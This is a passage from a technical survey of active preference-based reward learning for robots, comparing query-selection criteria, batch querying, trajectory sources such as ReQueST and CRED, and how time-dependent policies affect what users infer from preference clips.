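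Bıyık and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal. Their proof relies on the fact that, in a list of questions fixed in advance, each question is worth less on average if others come before it. If the best question is not worth asking now, a longer list will not be either. But the robot adapts its questions to the answers it receives. A surprising answer can leave it less certain than before and make a later question unusually valuable, so the robot can sometimes gain by continuing to ask.

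The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing one question at a time by information gain is guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later paper from the same group, states that no such guarantee applies, because the required property does not hold once questions depend on earlier answers. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but only for the volume removed. Two identical trajectories remove the most volume, so the guarantee is a poor indication of how much the robot learns.

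### Learning only what changes the behaviour

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally worth removing. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) object that many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so questions that distinguish between those weights waste the user's time. Outside robotics, *Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models* makes the related point that the most informative data about a model's parameters are not always the best for reducing its prediction errors.

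Suppose the arm can take only two routes in the user's kitchen, with features (3, 1) and (1, 2). Users with weights (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) both prefer the first route, and only the user with weights (0, 1) prefers the second. The robot has no practical reason to distinguish between the first two users.

Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two weight vectors agree on whatever matters. The score of a question is the agreement the robot can expect after hearing the answer:

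score = average over answers of [ average of f(w, w′) for two draws from the updated belief ]

If the two draws nearly always agree, the robot has enough information, even if it is still unsure of the weights. In the kitchen, f is 1 if the same route is best under both weight vectors and 0 otherwise. If all three users are equally likely, two draws agree 56% of the time before the robot asks any questions. The table compares two questions the robot could ask in simulation, where more extreme routes are available.

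| Features of the two trajectories | What the answer separates | Information gain (bits) | Expected agreement on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (0, 4) | (0, 1) from the other two | 0.84 | 98% |
| (4, 0) and (0, 10) | (1, 0) from the other two | 0.84 | 67% |

Information gain cannot choose between them. The new score picks the first, which all but settles which route to take.

The program can reweight its existing sample for each possible answer instead of drawing a new one. Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their score, in which f rewards certainty about the weights themselves. They credit Wilde, Kulić and Smith with a 2020 alternative that shows the user the best trajectory for each of two plausible reward functions, chosen so that the robot would perform badly if it confused the two. That method has to compute the best trajectory for every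 reward function it considers, which is often slow.

The experiments used three versions of f. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The second compares the probabilities they assign to a set of trajectories. The third uses the EPIC distance, an established measure that ignores differences between reward functions that don't affect which policy is best.

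In each experiment, the program asked its questions in one setting and then had to use the reward function in another:

- In an artificial problem with 15 features, ten of the features were distributed differently in the second setting.
- In a simulation of a robot feeding a patient, the program asked about one model of arm, a Sawyer, and had to learn where to hold the spoon with another, a Jaco.
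- In a language task, it asked about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and had to judge writing quality in a philosophy forum.

The new scores beat information gain in all three experiments, by up to 85%. All the answers came from simulated users, whose choices matched their reward function about 95% of the time. The method also requires more from the designer, who must supply trajectories or comparisons that represent the place where the robot will work. If the designer in the kitchen example forgot a third route, the robot could stop asking questions too early.

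### Asking several questions at once

After each answer, the program must draw new weights and search again for the best pair, while the user waits. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed choosing ten questions at a time. Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), a summary from their laboratory, reports that the average time per question in five simulated tasks was between 79 and 189 seconds when the program composed questions one at a time, and about 4 to 6 seconds in batches. Batches also let several people with similar preferences answer in parallel.

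The drawback is that the program cannot use the first nine answers in a batch to choose the tenth question. It also cannot simply take the ten pairs with the highest scores, since these are often nearly the same question. It needs pairs that are both informative and different from each other. Checking every possible batch is impractical because there are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten pairs from a shortlist of 200.

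A simple shortcut, successive elimination, finds the two most similar pairs on the shortlist, drops the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, added a more principled method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. In the simplest case, the score of a batch of two questions is

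score = (gain₁ × gain₂)² × (1 − similarity²)

where similarity runs from 0 for unrelated questions to 1 for identical ones. Two questions worth 0.5 bits each with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.012. Replacing one of them with a question worth only 0.4 bits, but with a similarity of 0.1 to the other, raises the score to 0.040. The program builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that raises the score most.

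With 100 simulated users in each of five tasks, this method learned fastest of the batch methods in four tasks. Successive elimination was fastest in the fifth, a spacecraft landing, and was generally second best. Choosing the ten highest-scoring questions was the worst strategy overall. Batch questions took about 3 seconds each to generate, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for questions generated one at a time. In the tossing and landing tasks, the batch method also needed fewer questions than the one-at-a-time method, because the search for single questions often got stuck on poor ones.

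Batching accounts for only part of the difference in speed. The batch methods also chose from 500,000 pairs prepared in advance, while the one-at-a-time method searched the continuous space of trajectories. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh acknowledge this, but point out that even with a prepared set, the one-at-a-time method would have to score every pair and draw new weights after each answer.

Ten people also answered 150 questions each in the driving and tossing tasks, in batches chosen by successive elimination with the older volume-removal score. About 70 questions were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. The learned weights reflected real differences between people, such as which basket they aimed for. But the study had no comparison group, so the evidence that one way of building batches is better than another comes only from simulations.

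### When answers change or the model is wrong

All these scores assume that the earlier answers are reliable and that the model interpreting them is right. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when these assumptions fail. Their motivating example is a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. In an earlier study, people answered 60 such comparisons a day for ten days. Many weighed the patients' features differently from one day to the next, and on some repeated comparisons people gave something other than their usual answer 10 to 18% of the time.

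Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people in each condition, who each answered up to 50 comparisons between cases with 3 to 15 features. They compared random questions with two active methods of choosing them. One was a form of information gain, and the other chose the question closest to the boundary between the two predicted answers. Like volume removal, this second method doesn't account for whether the person finds the choice hard. They then tested how well the program predicted each person's answers to 1,000 new comparisons.

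In one set of simulations, people changed their preferences partway through. Some began to consider only one feature, others considered more features than before, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, information gain recovered well and usually overtook random questions again, within 10 to 20 comparisons in several cases. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to refine a belief that was now out of date, while the random questions had not depended on that belief.

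In other simulations, the program assumed a linear reward function, but the person used a different rule. When people followed a small decision tree ("if the patient is over 50, then…"), active selection was at best slightly better than random selection, and with few features it was sometimes worse. It kept an advantage when the person's rule was nearly linear, with only a few interactions between features. The advantage of active selection shrank as the program lacked more of the features that people used.

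The effect of inconsistent answers depended on why they were inconsistent. Information gain beat random questions, even when mistakes were frequent, if people had fixed weights and made their mistakes on close calls, roughly as the Bradley–Terry rule assumes. If people's weights varied from one question to the next, both active methods did about as well as random questions at almost every level of variation.

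These were simulated people judging short lists of numbers, so the thresholds may not carry over to robot motions, but the same conditions could easily arise there. Someone who has never seen a robot arm carry hot coffee may change their mind about speed after watching it twenty times. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a program could give early answers less weight, or consider a wider range of reward functions from the start. But a designer needs some idea of which problem to expect, since discounting early answers wastes good evidence if the user's preferences were stable.

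## Should the examples come from policies, from an optimiser or from recorded behaviour?

Information gain and other selection criteria can only rank questions that can be made from the available trajectories. Those trajectories can come from a bank of recordings, from policies, or from an optimiser that searches for a trajectory directly. The source also affects how much computation the robot needs and how much danger it creates.

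### Recorded trajectories

A bank of recordings is the simplest source. The robot has already carried out each run, so the motion is possible, and the program can compute the features in advance. But the robot cannot ask about anything missing from the bank. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) object in *CRED* that a bank may lack the rare situations that would reveal what a user wants.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of choosing examples when the learner has a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot try anything new, as with records of patients in intensive care. The first shows the two recorded runs for which plausible reward functions disagree most about which is better. The second uses the recordings to build a model of how the world responds to actions. It works out the best policy for each plausible reward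 function, simulates these policies in the model, and shows the two simulated runs that cause the most disagreement.

The table gives the average number of questions each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The method in the last column could also act in the task and so improve its model along the way.

| Simulated task | Pairs of recorded runs | Policies run in a learned model | Policies run in the task itself |
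|---|---|---|---|
| Small artificial problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid navigation | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The proofs by Pace and colleagues help to explain the difference. With recorded pairs, the number of questions needed depends on how well the recordings cover what the best policy would do. Simulated runs remove this dependence when learning the reward, but training the model still requires good recordings. The program must also penalise runs that enter situations where the model is uncertain, or it will waste questions on events the model can't predict.

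Choosing queries from a bank can still work well enough. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) describes tests on the controller of a simulated wheeled robot. Composing new queries always gave the best results, but choosing from a sample of controller settings sometimes did about as well. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) reports that well-chosen pairs from a fixed dataset and new pairs generated by the current controller can both beat random pairs.

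### Why policies make good options

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017) give a theoretical reason to build questions from policies in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. Their robot can ask one multiple-choice question with k options before it must act. The goal is for the plan it chooses after the answer to score as well as possible, so learning about the reward function is useful only if it improves that plan. The user always answers without error.

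Suppose the arm can take three routes in the kitchen, and the robot considers the same three users as before, all equally likely. The features are clearance from the person and clearance from the laptop.

| Route | Score for (1, 0) | Score for (0, 1) | Score for (0.7, 0.7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person route, features (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 1.70 |
| Laptop route, features (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.70 |
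| Compromise, features (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.27 |

If the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is the compromise, which scores 2.27 on average. It could ask, "Do you care about the laptop at all?" If the user says no, the weights must be (1, 0), and the person route scores 3. If the user says yes, two candidates remain. Across these two, the laptop route averages 2.55 and the compromise 2.4, so the robot takes the laptop route. The expected score from asking is therefore 2.7.

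The robot could also ask the user to choose between the person route and the laptop route. Each user would then get the one that suits them better, so nobody would do worse than with the question in words.

The robot can replace any question in the same way. It finds the best policy to follow after each possible answer and offers those policies as the options. The best question with k answers can therefore always be a choice between k policies, a result that Zhang and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Cohn, Singh and Durfee.

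They also prove that every policy in the best set is optimal for the average reward function of some group of candidates. For example, the laptop route is the best plan for the average of (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7).

### Building the question

The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the robot cannot check every set. It builds one greedily:

1. It starts with the policy that has the highest expected score under its current belief.
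2. It adds the policy that most increases the value of the set.
3. It repeats step 2 until it has k policies.

The value of a set is the expected score if the user picks a favourite from it and the robot follows that policy:

value = sum over candidates of (probability of the candidate × score of the best policy in the set for that candidate)

In the kitchen, the robot starts with the compromise and then adds the person route. This raises the score for (1, 0) from 2 to 3 and the value of the set from 2.27 to 2.6. The best pair, the person route and the laptop route, has a value of 2.7.

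Other researchers had already proposed greedy construction, but their method examined every option at each step. Zhang and colleagues write step 2 as a mixed integer linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Ordinary variables describe a policy by how often it is expected to take each action in each state. For each candidate reward function, an on/off variable indicates whether the new policy improves on the options already in the set. The computation can still become very slow when there are many candidates.

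The greedy set is guaranteed to reach at least this fraction of the best possible value:

1 − ((k − 1) / k)ᵏ

The guaranteed fraction is 75% for two options and 68% for four, and it never falls below 63%. But it applies to the total score, not to the improvement from asking. In the kitchen, 75% of 2.7 is about 2.03, which is less than the robot would get without asking, so the guarantee can't show that a question is worth the user's time.

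In a simulated grid where a robot collected rocks without knowing which ones the user wanted, the method did much better than its guarantee. With ten candidate reward functions and two options per question, the greedy question was nearly as valuable as the best one and took far less time to find. It was always better than the best of ten randomly generated questions. It was also better than the best of 50 when one candidate user valued the rocks they wanted five times as much as the other users did, because random generation rarely produced a policy that collected those rocks.

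### From policies to runs that people can watch

A policy covers every state, which is too much for a person to take in, so the robot has to ask about short runs instead. Zhang and colleagues look for the trajectory query whose answer best predicts which policy the user would have picked. They call this step projection:

1. For each policy in the question, the robot finds the candidate reward functions for which that policy beats the other options, and picks one of them.
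2. It computes the best policy for that reward function alone.
3. It simulates short runs of these new policies from each possible starting state. For each state, it estimates how uncertain it would still be about the user's choice of policy after hearing which run they prefer.
4. It shows the runs from the state where this remaining uncertainty is lowest.

Step 2 is needed because a policy that is best on average for several users may not resemble what any one of them wants. The researchers modelled the answers by assuming, as Wilson and colleagues did, that users pick the run closest to what they would do themselves.

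They used simulated users to compare projection with the two strategies from that study, query by disagreement and expected belief change. With two options, projection produced better plans in the rock task, and its advantage was larger when some users had more at stake than others.

In a driving task, for example, the robot considered five kinds of driver, including one who avoids other cars and one who tries to hit them. Query by disagreement picked the runs furthest to the left and right because they differed most, but the user's answer would not have revealed whether they wanted to hit other cars. Comparing a run down the middle with one at the side would have settled this.

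The advantage shrinks as the number of options grows. With ten candidates and eight options, the runs were also much less informative than the policies they represented. Projection remained the best method when the robot could ask a few questions in a row, but when it can ask many, it does better by ruling out about half of the remaining candidates each time. The researchers left the study of users who make mistakes to future work, so the method is untested under the Bradley–Terry rule or any other model in which users make errors.

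### Searching for a trajectory directly

The viewer sees only one run of a policy, so a program can also search for an informative run without computing a policy. Sadigh and colleagues did this for cars whose motion they could calculate. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to robots that start without information about how the world works or which states are dangerous. Its method is called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation".

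The program first trains a model of the world on recorded behaviour, such as random movements. It then composes trajectories in the model by maximising

usefulness of the trajectory + λ × log(probability of the trajectory in the model)

A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic, while a small one lets the program depart from what the model considers likely. The program composes four kinds of trajectory, each with its own measure of usefulness:

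- **Uncertain:** several neural networks, all trained on the user's answers so far, disagree about the reward.
- **High predicted reward:** the program expects the user to approve. If the user disapproves, the program has found an error that the robot would otherwise have exploited.
- **Low predicted reward:** the program expects the user to object, so the user can confirm or correct its idea of danger.
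- **Novel:** the trajectory is unlike anything the user has labelled.

In the experiments, the user labelled each step as good, unsafe or neutral instead of comparing two trajectories. Reddy and colleagues note that the synthesised behaviour could also be used in comparisons, but they did not test this.

All the users were simulated. In a navigation task, the robot trained in one corner of a square, close to the goal, but started the test in the opposite corner, next to a trap. Two comparison methods showed the user only runs from the training setting, so the user almost never saw the trap. Their agents never reached the goal in the test, and about 75% ended in the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its final agent never entered the trap. It reached the goal in roughly 60 to 80% of tests, according to Leike and Reddy's (2019) summary of the work, *Learning human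 objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*.

This test strongly favoured ReQueST. Each query was a single jump from the starting point to any position in the square, which the robot could not have made in reality. When the robot was tested in the setting it had trained in, ReQueST did no better than the methods that showed real runs, and sometimes worse. The same was true of a digit-recognition task.

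ReQueST did outperform both methods in a car-racing video game where training and testing conditions were the same. However, it worked best there when every trajectory was forced to follow the model. Trajectories composed with more freedom produced incomprehensible videos.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. Feedback took only ten hours. To give it, a contractor watched clips and drew a curve showing how good each moment was.

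The resulting agent collected two apples on average, compared with one for random movement. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error collected all three, but only after falling more than 900 times. ReQueST training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes while they explored. Most of the human effort went into the model, so the method makes more sense if the robot can reuse the model for many tasks.

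### Imagined preferences and imagined scenes

CRED, the method that Tung and colleagues developed, combines policies or optimisers with information gain. The name stands for "counterfactual reasoning and environment design". The counterfactual part asks what the robot would do if a particular guess about the user were true:

1. The program draws many weight vectors from its belief and keeps a few that point in very different directions.
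2. For each one, it finds the best trajectory, either by computing a policy and running it or by optimising the trajectory directly.
3. It calculates the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and keeps the best pair.

Each trajectory is therefore a sensible plan for some plausible user. But if the laptop sits in a corner that no sensible route goes near, the robot learns nothing about the laptop from even the best pair, so CRED also changes the scene. An outer search proposes a layout, runs the three steps in it, and uses the resulting information gain to choose the next layout. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts how good untried layouts will be from those already tried. The robot then shows the most informative pair found, in the imagined scene that produced it.

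This works only if people care about the same things in every scene. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) state this assumption in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, an earlier version of the work. Someone who lets the arm pass over a closed laptop but not an open one would violate it, unless the features include whether the laptop is open.

The 2026 simulations used ten simulated users in each of three tasks: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table and choosing a delivery route. Accuracy was the correlation between the learned and true rewards, where 1 is a perfect match. CRED scored 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 respectively, higher than either of two standard methods in a fixed scene. Removing the imagined preferences or the scene design made learning slower or less accurate.

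Random runs in random scenes were competitive in the delivery task. These runs did not have to reach the goal, so they could vary more. The user study tested whether people could understand them.

Tung and colleagues recruited 25 people, who each tried three methods on the table task and the delivery task and answered six queries per task. The methods were CRED, random runs in random scenes, and runs from a policy that was best for the robot's average belief, with some random actions added. Participants saw the trajectories as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene. The table gives medians.

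| | CRED | Random runs, random scenes | Policy for the average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| "It was easy to choose" (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

CRED was significantly better than both alternatives, except that its accuracy lead over random runs in the table task was not significant. Sensible plans for different users therefore seem easier to compare than random motions, though random motions can be informative to a simulated user who never gets confused.

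The researchers assigned the participants' preferences, telling them to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, so that there would be a true reward to compare with. The study also did not test imagined preferences in an ordinary scene, so it cannot show how much the scene design helped. CRED's main drawback is the computation it needs, since it has to find a set of optimal trajectories for every layout it considers.

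### Does the robot need to show bad behaviour?

Projection and CRED both show behaviour that would be best for some plausible user, so the robot will never ask about spilling coffee on the laptop unless it believes that someone might want that. This may not matter if the reward is linear and the features are right, because the robot can learn from comparing two safe routes that clearance is valuable and infer that having none is bad.

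A neural network may extrapolate badly. In Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, the early reward model had been trained only on demonstrations that moved up and to the right to reach the goal. It predicted a higher reward for going even further in that direction, which would have led the robot towards the trap.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that large reward models for robots need much more data on bad behaviour. These models score a robot's progress from a video and the instruction it was given. The researchers tested three of them on videos of real robots that human evaluators had scored. For each pair of runs with different human scores, they checked whether the model gave the higher score to the same run as the evaluators did. Guessing would give 50% agreement. The models agreed with people on 72 to 77% of pairs in simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52 to 62%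 when the robot had to use a tool. In one video, a robot spilled some nuts outside the plate while pouring them from a cup, yet two of the models kept raising its score.

The researchers then gave only one of the models examples of failure before it scored new runs. Describing the failures in words made little difference. Adding videos of them improved accuracy by about 8% in simple tasks. In the hardest tasks, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for each moment of the failed run. The failures came from the same tasks as the test videos, so the benefit for an unfamiliar task could be smaller.

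Tian and colleagues also respond to several objections:

- **The models have already seen failures on the internet.** They reply that such videos rarely show robots, and rarely come with human judgements of which behaviour to penalise.
- **The models lack senses such as touch.** People can judge these runs accurately without feeling the forces involved, so missing senses cannot fully explain the errors.
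- **The models could report when they are unsure.** A model that has seen only successes has no data from which to learn how often it mistakes a failure for a success.
- **Designers could write formal rules instead.** The researchers accept that rules may complement learned rewards, but point out that rules have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world.

Their evidence concerns general models trained for many tasks and users, so it applies less directly to a robot that learns a few weights from one person. Bad examples also use up questions, and Pace and colleagues count avoiding low-reward trajectories as an advantage of simulated policies. In the ReQueST experiments, however, leaving out the trajectories with low predicted reward hurt more than any other omission in car racing, where unsafe states were otherwise rare, though it made no difference in navigation.

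The best choice therefore depends on what the robot still has to learn. If it needs to choose between two good plans, it should show the user good plans. If an optimiser will later search for the behaviour that the reward model scores highest, the user should also see some behaviour that the model might score too highly. Tian and colleagues consider failures that look like progress especially informative. An arm that delivers the coffee on time but brushes the laptop is a better example than one that drops the mug at once.

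### Why the bad examples usually come from simulation

Demonstrating bad behaviour on a real robot arm is dangerous, and even harmless failures take time because someone has to put the objects back after each run. In simulation, the robot can spill the same cup a thousand times, start every run from exactly the same state, and show the user accidents that would be unacceptable in a real kitchen.

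Robots also fail without anyone planning it, and Tian and colleagues urge laboratories and companies to stop discarding recordings of these failures. *Kairos* (2026) describes a system that searches robot logs for collisions, slips and near misses, and pairs them with other runs of the same task. The system judges which run is better by criteria such as stable contact and safety margin, so the preferences reflect general standards of good execution rather than one user's wishes.

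Simulated failures are only as accurate as the simulator, and spilled liquids, soft objects and collisions are among the hardest things to simulate. Video models may help. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes how researchers use them to generate robot behaviour that nobody has recorded. Tian and colleagues want such models to learn to generate failures too, starting from a small number of real ones.

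A learned simulator does not always need accidents in its training data. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every unsafe run from the data for their world model, the final agent was not significantly less safe, because people could still mark the moments when it came close to the edge. But some dangers have no such warning signs. In their example, a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, and nothing looks wrong until the gripper opens. They suggest training the model on dropped plastic cups, in the hope that what it learns carries over to porcelain.

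## What difference does it make whether the policy depends on time?

Several of the methods for composing queries compute policies and show the user runs of them. Whoever programs such a method must decide whether the policy may use the time. Using it makes possible some behaviour that a user might want to see, but the policy can then act differently in two situations that look identical to the user.

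### What the policy can use

*Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (He and Cevher, 2023) distinguishes policies by the information used to choose each action. Here, sₜ is the state at step t, and aₜ is the action the robot takes in that state.

| Policy | Rule | What the choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | aₜ = π(sₜ) | The current state |
| Time-dependent | aₜ = πₜ(sₜ) | The current state and the step number |
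| History-dependent | aₜ = πₜ(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ) | Everything that has happened in the run |

Any of these policies can be deterministic, with one action for each case, or random, with a probability for each action.

Many more policies are possible when the choice of action can depend on the step number. In a task with ten states, two actions and five steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic stationary policies and 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic time-dependent ones. Whether a policy is stationary or time-dependent is defined within a single run, so a robot that computes a new stationary policy after every answer still follows a stationary policy in each run it shows.

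### When the best policy needs a clock

A stationary policy is enough for a never-ending task with constant discounting, where a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its size, with γ below 1. In the textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) prove that some deterministic stationary policy then does at least as well, from every starting state, as any policy that uses randomness or remembers the whole run. Each time the robot reaches a given state, it faces the same task, with infinitely many steps ahead. The time already spent multiplies all later rewards by the same factor, so it does not affect which action is best.

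A fixed deadline changes this, because a robot with two steps left faces a different task from a robot with twenty. The program finds the best policy by working backwards from the end:

Qₕ(s, a) = reward for action a in state s + average, over the possible next states, of the highest Qₕ₊₁ there

Qₕ(s, a) is the most reward the robot can expect from step h onwards if it begins with action a in state s. After the last step, Q is zero. In state s, the best action at step h is the one with the highest Qₕ, and it can differ from the best action in the same state at another step.

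*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a very simple task of this kind. The robot starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for 1 point. It can never leave B, and it loses 1 point for every further step there. In a ten-step run, the best plan is to stay in A for nine steps and jump on the tenth, for a total of 1 point. A stationary policy can't depend on the step number, so the best one never jumps and scores 0.

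A robot with a deadline does not always need to keep track of time. In another task, the robot has three steps to reach one of two goals on a grid, and it loses a point for every move. It should head for the nearest goal if it can get there in time and otherwise stay put. If it starts close enough, it remains close enough as it approaches, so it can choose each move from its position alone.

A deadline can also produce behaviour that makes sense only because the run is about to end. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in a limited time. When the policy had access to the remaining time, the robot hopped efficiently and then threw itself forward at the end, like a runner at a finish line. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

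This matters for preference queries because the end of a run is often just where the designer stopped the clip. If a planner treats that point as the end of the task, it may show the user a final dive that nobody would want in a longer run. For tasks that continue past the cutoff, Pardo and colleagues add the estimated value of the last state to the reward collected, which rewards the robot for finishing in a good position. With this correction, their hopping robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps after training in runs of only 200.

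### Two runs or sixteen

Suppose a robot stands at a sink and either washes or dries a dish at each of four steps. There are plenty of dishes for both jobs. The state records only that the robot is at the sink, so it is the same at every step.

A deterministic stationary policy must do the same thing every time. There are two such policies, one producing a run of four washes and the other a run of four dries. A time-dependent policy can choose separately at each step, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible runs. These runs include every number of washes from zero to four.

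Suppose that the user wants two of each, and that a run loses a point for every wash above or below two. Both stationary runs score −2, so the user picks between them at random. A user who doesn't mind how the robot divides the work would also pick at random. The table compares this query with one that needs a time-dependent policy, for a robot that considers both kinds of user equally likely.

| Query | Chance of picking the first run if the user wants two of each | Chance if the user doesn't mind | Information gain (bits) |
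|---|---|---|---|
| Four washes, or four dries | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two of each, or four washes | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The stationary query can also mislead the robot. Suppose the robot considers three users equally likely: one who wants only washing, one who wants only drying and one who wants two of each. If the user picks the run with four washes, the probability of the first user rises from 33% to 65%, while that of the third stays at 33%. If the user actually wants two of each and chose at random, their answer has made the robot favour a preference they don't hold.

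A random stationary policy helps a little. If the robot tosses a fair coin at each step, 6 of the 16 equally likely runs contain two washes and two dries, so it shows a balanced run 37.5% of the time. No other probability of washing does better. The user judges the single run on the screen, which is unbalanced 62.5% of the time, even though the robot averages two washes and two dries, the same as a robot that plans to do two of each.

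With a simulator, the robot could generate runs by tossing the coin until one came out balanced, and show only that run. This would take between two and three attempts on average. The method becomes impractical when the timing has to be exact, because in a run of twenty steps, a particular order of washing and drying comes up about once in a million attempts.

The user may also care about order. Someone with a small draining rack might want the robot to alternate between washing and drying, while someone else might want all the washing finished first. Both runs contain two washes and two dries, so only a time-dependent policy can reliably produce a query that compares them. The robot also needs a feature that depends on order, such as the number of switches between jobs, because features with equal values in both runs cancel out.

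Trajectory optimisation does not have this limitation. A list of four actions is a simple time-dependent policy, since it assigns an action to each step. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls a policy open-loop if it fixes the behaviour from the starting situation and uses no feedback afterwards. An open-loop list can reproduce any of the sixteen runs, but it can't respond if a wet plate slips. A time-dependent policy can respond to the slip if it also checks the state.

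### What the viewer may conclude

The extra variety makes the robot harder to predict. If a viewer knows that the robot at the sink follows a deterministic stationary policy, they can work out the other three steps from the first. If the policy may depend on time, eight continuations are still possible after the first step. More generally, a viewer who has seen the robot act in a state knows what it will do on the next visit if the policy is deterministic and stationary, but only what it does there at that step if the policy depends on time.

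The viewer may also draw the wrong conclusion about what the robot is trying to achieve. Suppose the robot is in a corridor, with a goal worth 1 point one step to its left and a goal worth 3 points three steps to its right. The run ends when the robot reaches either goal or runs out of time. With three or more steps remaining, the robot should go right and collect 3 points. With two steps remaining, it can't reach the larger goal, so it should go left and collect 1.

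A viewer who didn't know about the deadline could be misled by seeing the robot go left. This viewer might start out thinking it equally likely that the left goal is worth 1 and the right goal 3, or the reverse, and expect the robot to choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, which favours the more valuable goal. Going left has a probability of 0.12 under the true values and 0.88 under the reversed ones, so the viewer would become 88% confident in the wrong values. A viewer who knew that two steps remained would learn nothing about the values from the move, because the robot would go left in either case.

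A viewer who knows the values could make a different mistake and decide that the robot is impatient. In a task without a deadline, a stationary policy would also go left if the discount factor γ were below 0.58, because the larger reward arrives two steps later and, discounted that much, would be worth less than 1.

The deadline can reverse the answer to a preference query too. Suppose the robot shows the user two clips. In one, it goes left and reaches the small goal within two steps. In the other, it takes two steps to the right. If the user judges by regret, the answer depends on how much time the user thinks is left.

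| | User knows that two steps remain | User assumes there is no deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of going left | 0 | 2 |
| Regret of going right | 1 | 0 |
| Chance of preferring left | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The user has the same values in both columns. If the robot accounts for the deadline but the user does not know about it, the user will probably prefer the clip that goes right. The robot will then lower its estimate of what the left goal is worth, even though the user's answer was sensible.

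In this corridor, a robot that starts with enough time goes straight to the larger goal, so the two choices appear only in different runs. In another task from Pardo and colleagues, two different choices can appear in the same run. A car is stuck behind a slow queue and must reach an exit before time runs out. If it stays in the queue, it has a 50% chance of advancing one place. If it tries to overtake, it has an 80% chance of advancing but a 10% chance of crashing.

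Suppose the car is one place from the exit, and that it stays where it is if it neither advances nor crashes. With two steps left, waiting first gives it a 90% chance of getting out in time, and overtaking first gives it 88%. With one step left, waiting gives it 50% and overtaking 80%. The best policy is therefore to wait once, then overtake if the queue has not moved. Someone who doesn't know how many steps are left might think the car has suddenly become reckless.

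Researchers have studied how people infer a robot's rule from its behaviour, but no published user study appears to compare stationary with time-dependent policies in preference queries, so the effects on viewers described here are inferred from worked examples. Real viewers might guess that the robot is in a hurry, or they might not try to work out a rule at all. They might also find a stationary policy hard to predict if it relies on details of the state they can't see or on random choices.

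### Putting the clock in the state and on the screen

A designer can keep the flexibility of a time-dependent policy by including the step number in the state, so that "at the sink" becomes "at the sink, step 3". A policy that depended on the original state and the step now depends only on the new state, so it counts as stationary. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this construction for any task with a fixed number of steps.

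The change saves no memory for a policy stored as a table, because the table needs an entry for every state at every step. Agarwal and colleagues point out that practitioners usually include time in the state anyway and let a neural network represent the policy more compactly. Pardo and colleagues gave their network one additional number, the time remaining. In tests on 19 simulated control tasks, this improved performance on several and made training more stable. The time elapsed would also work if every run had the same length, but the time remaining still works when the length varies.

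For some tasks, adding progress to the state is better than adding time. If the state at the sink includes the number of dishes washed so far, a stationary policy can be "wash until two are done, then dry".

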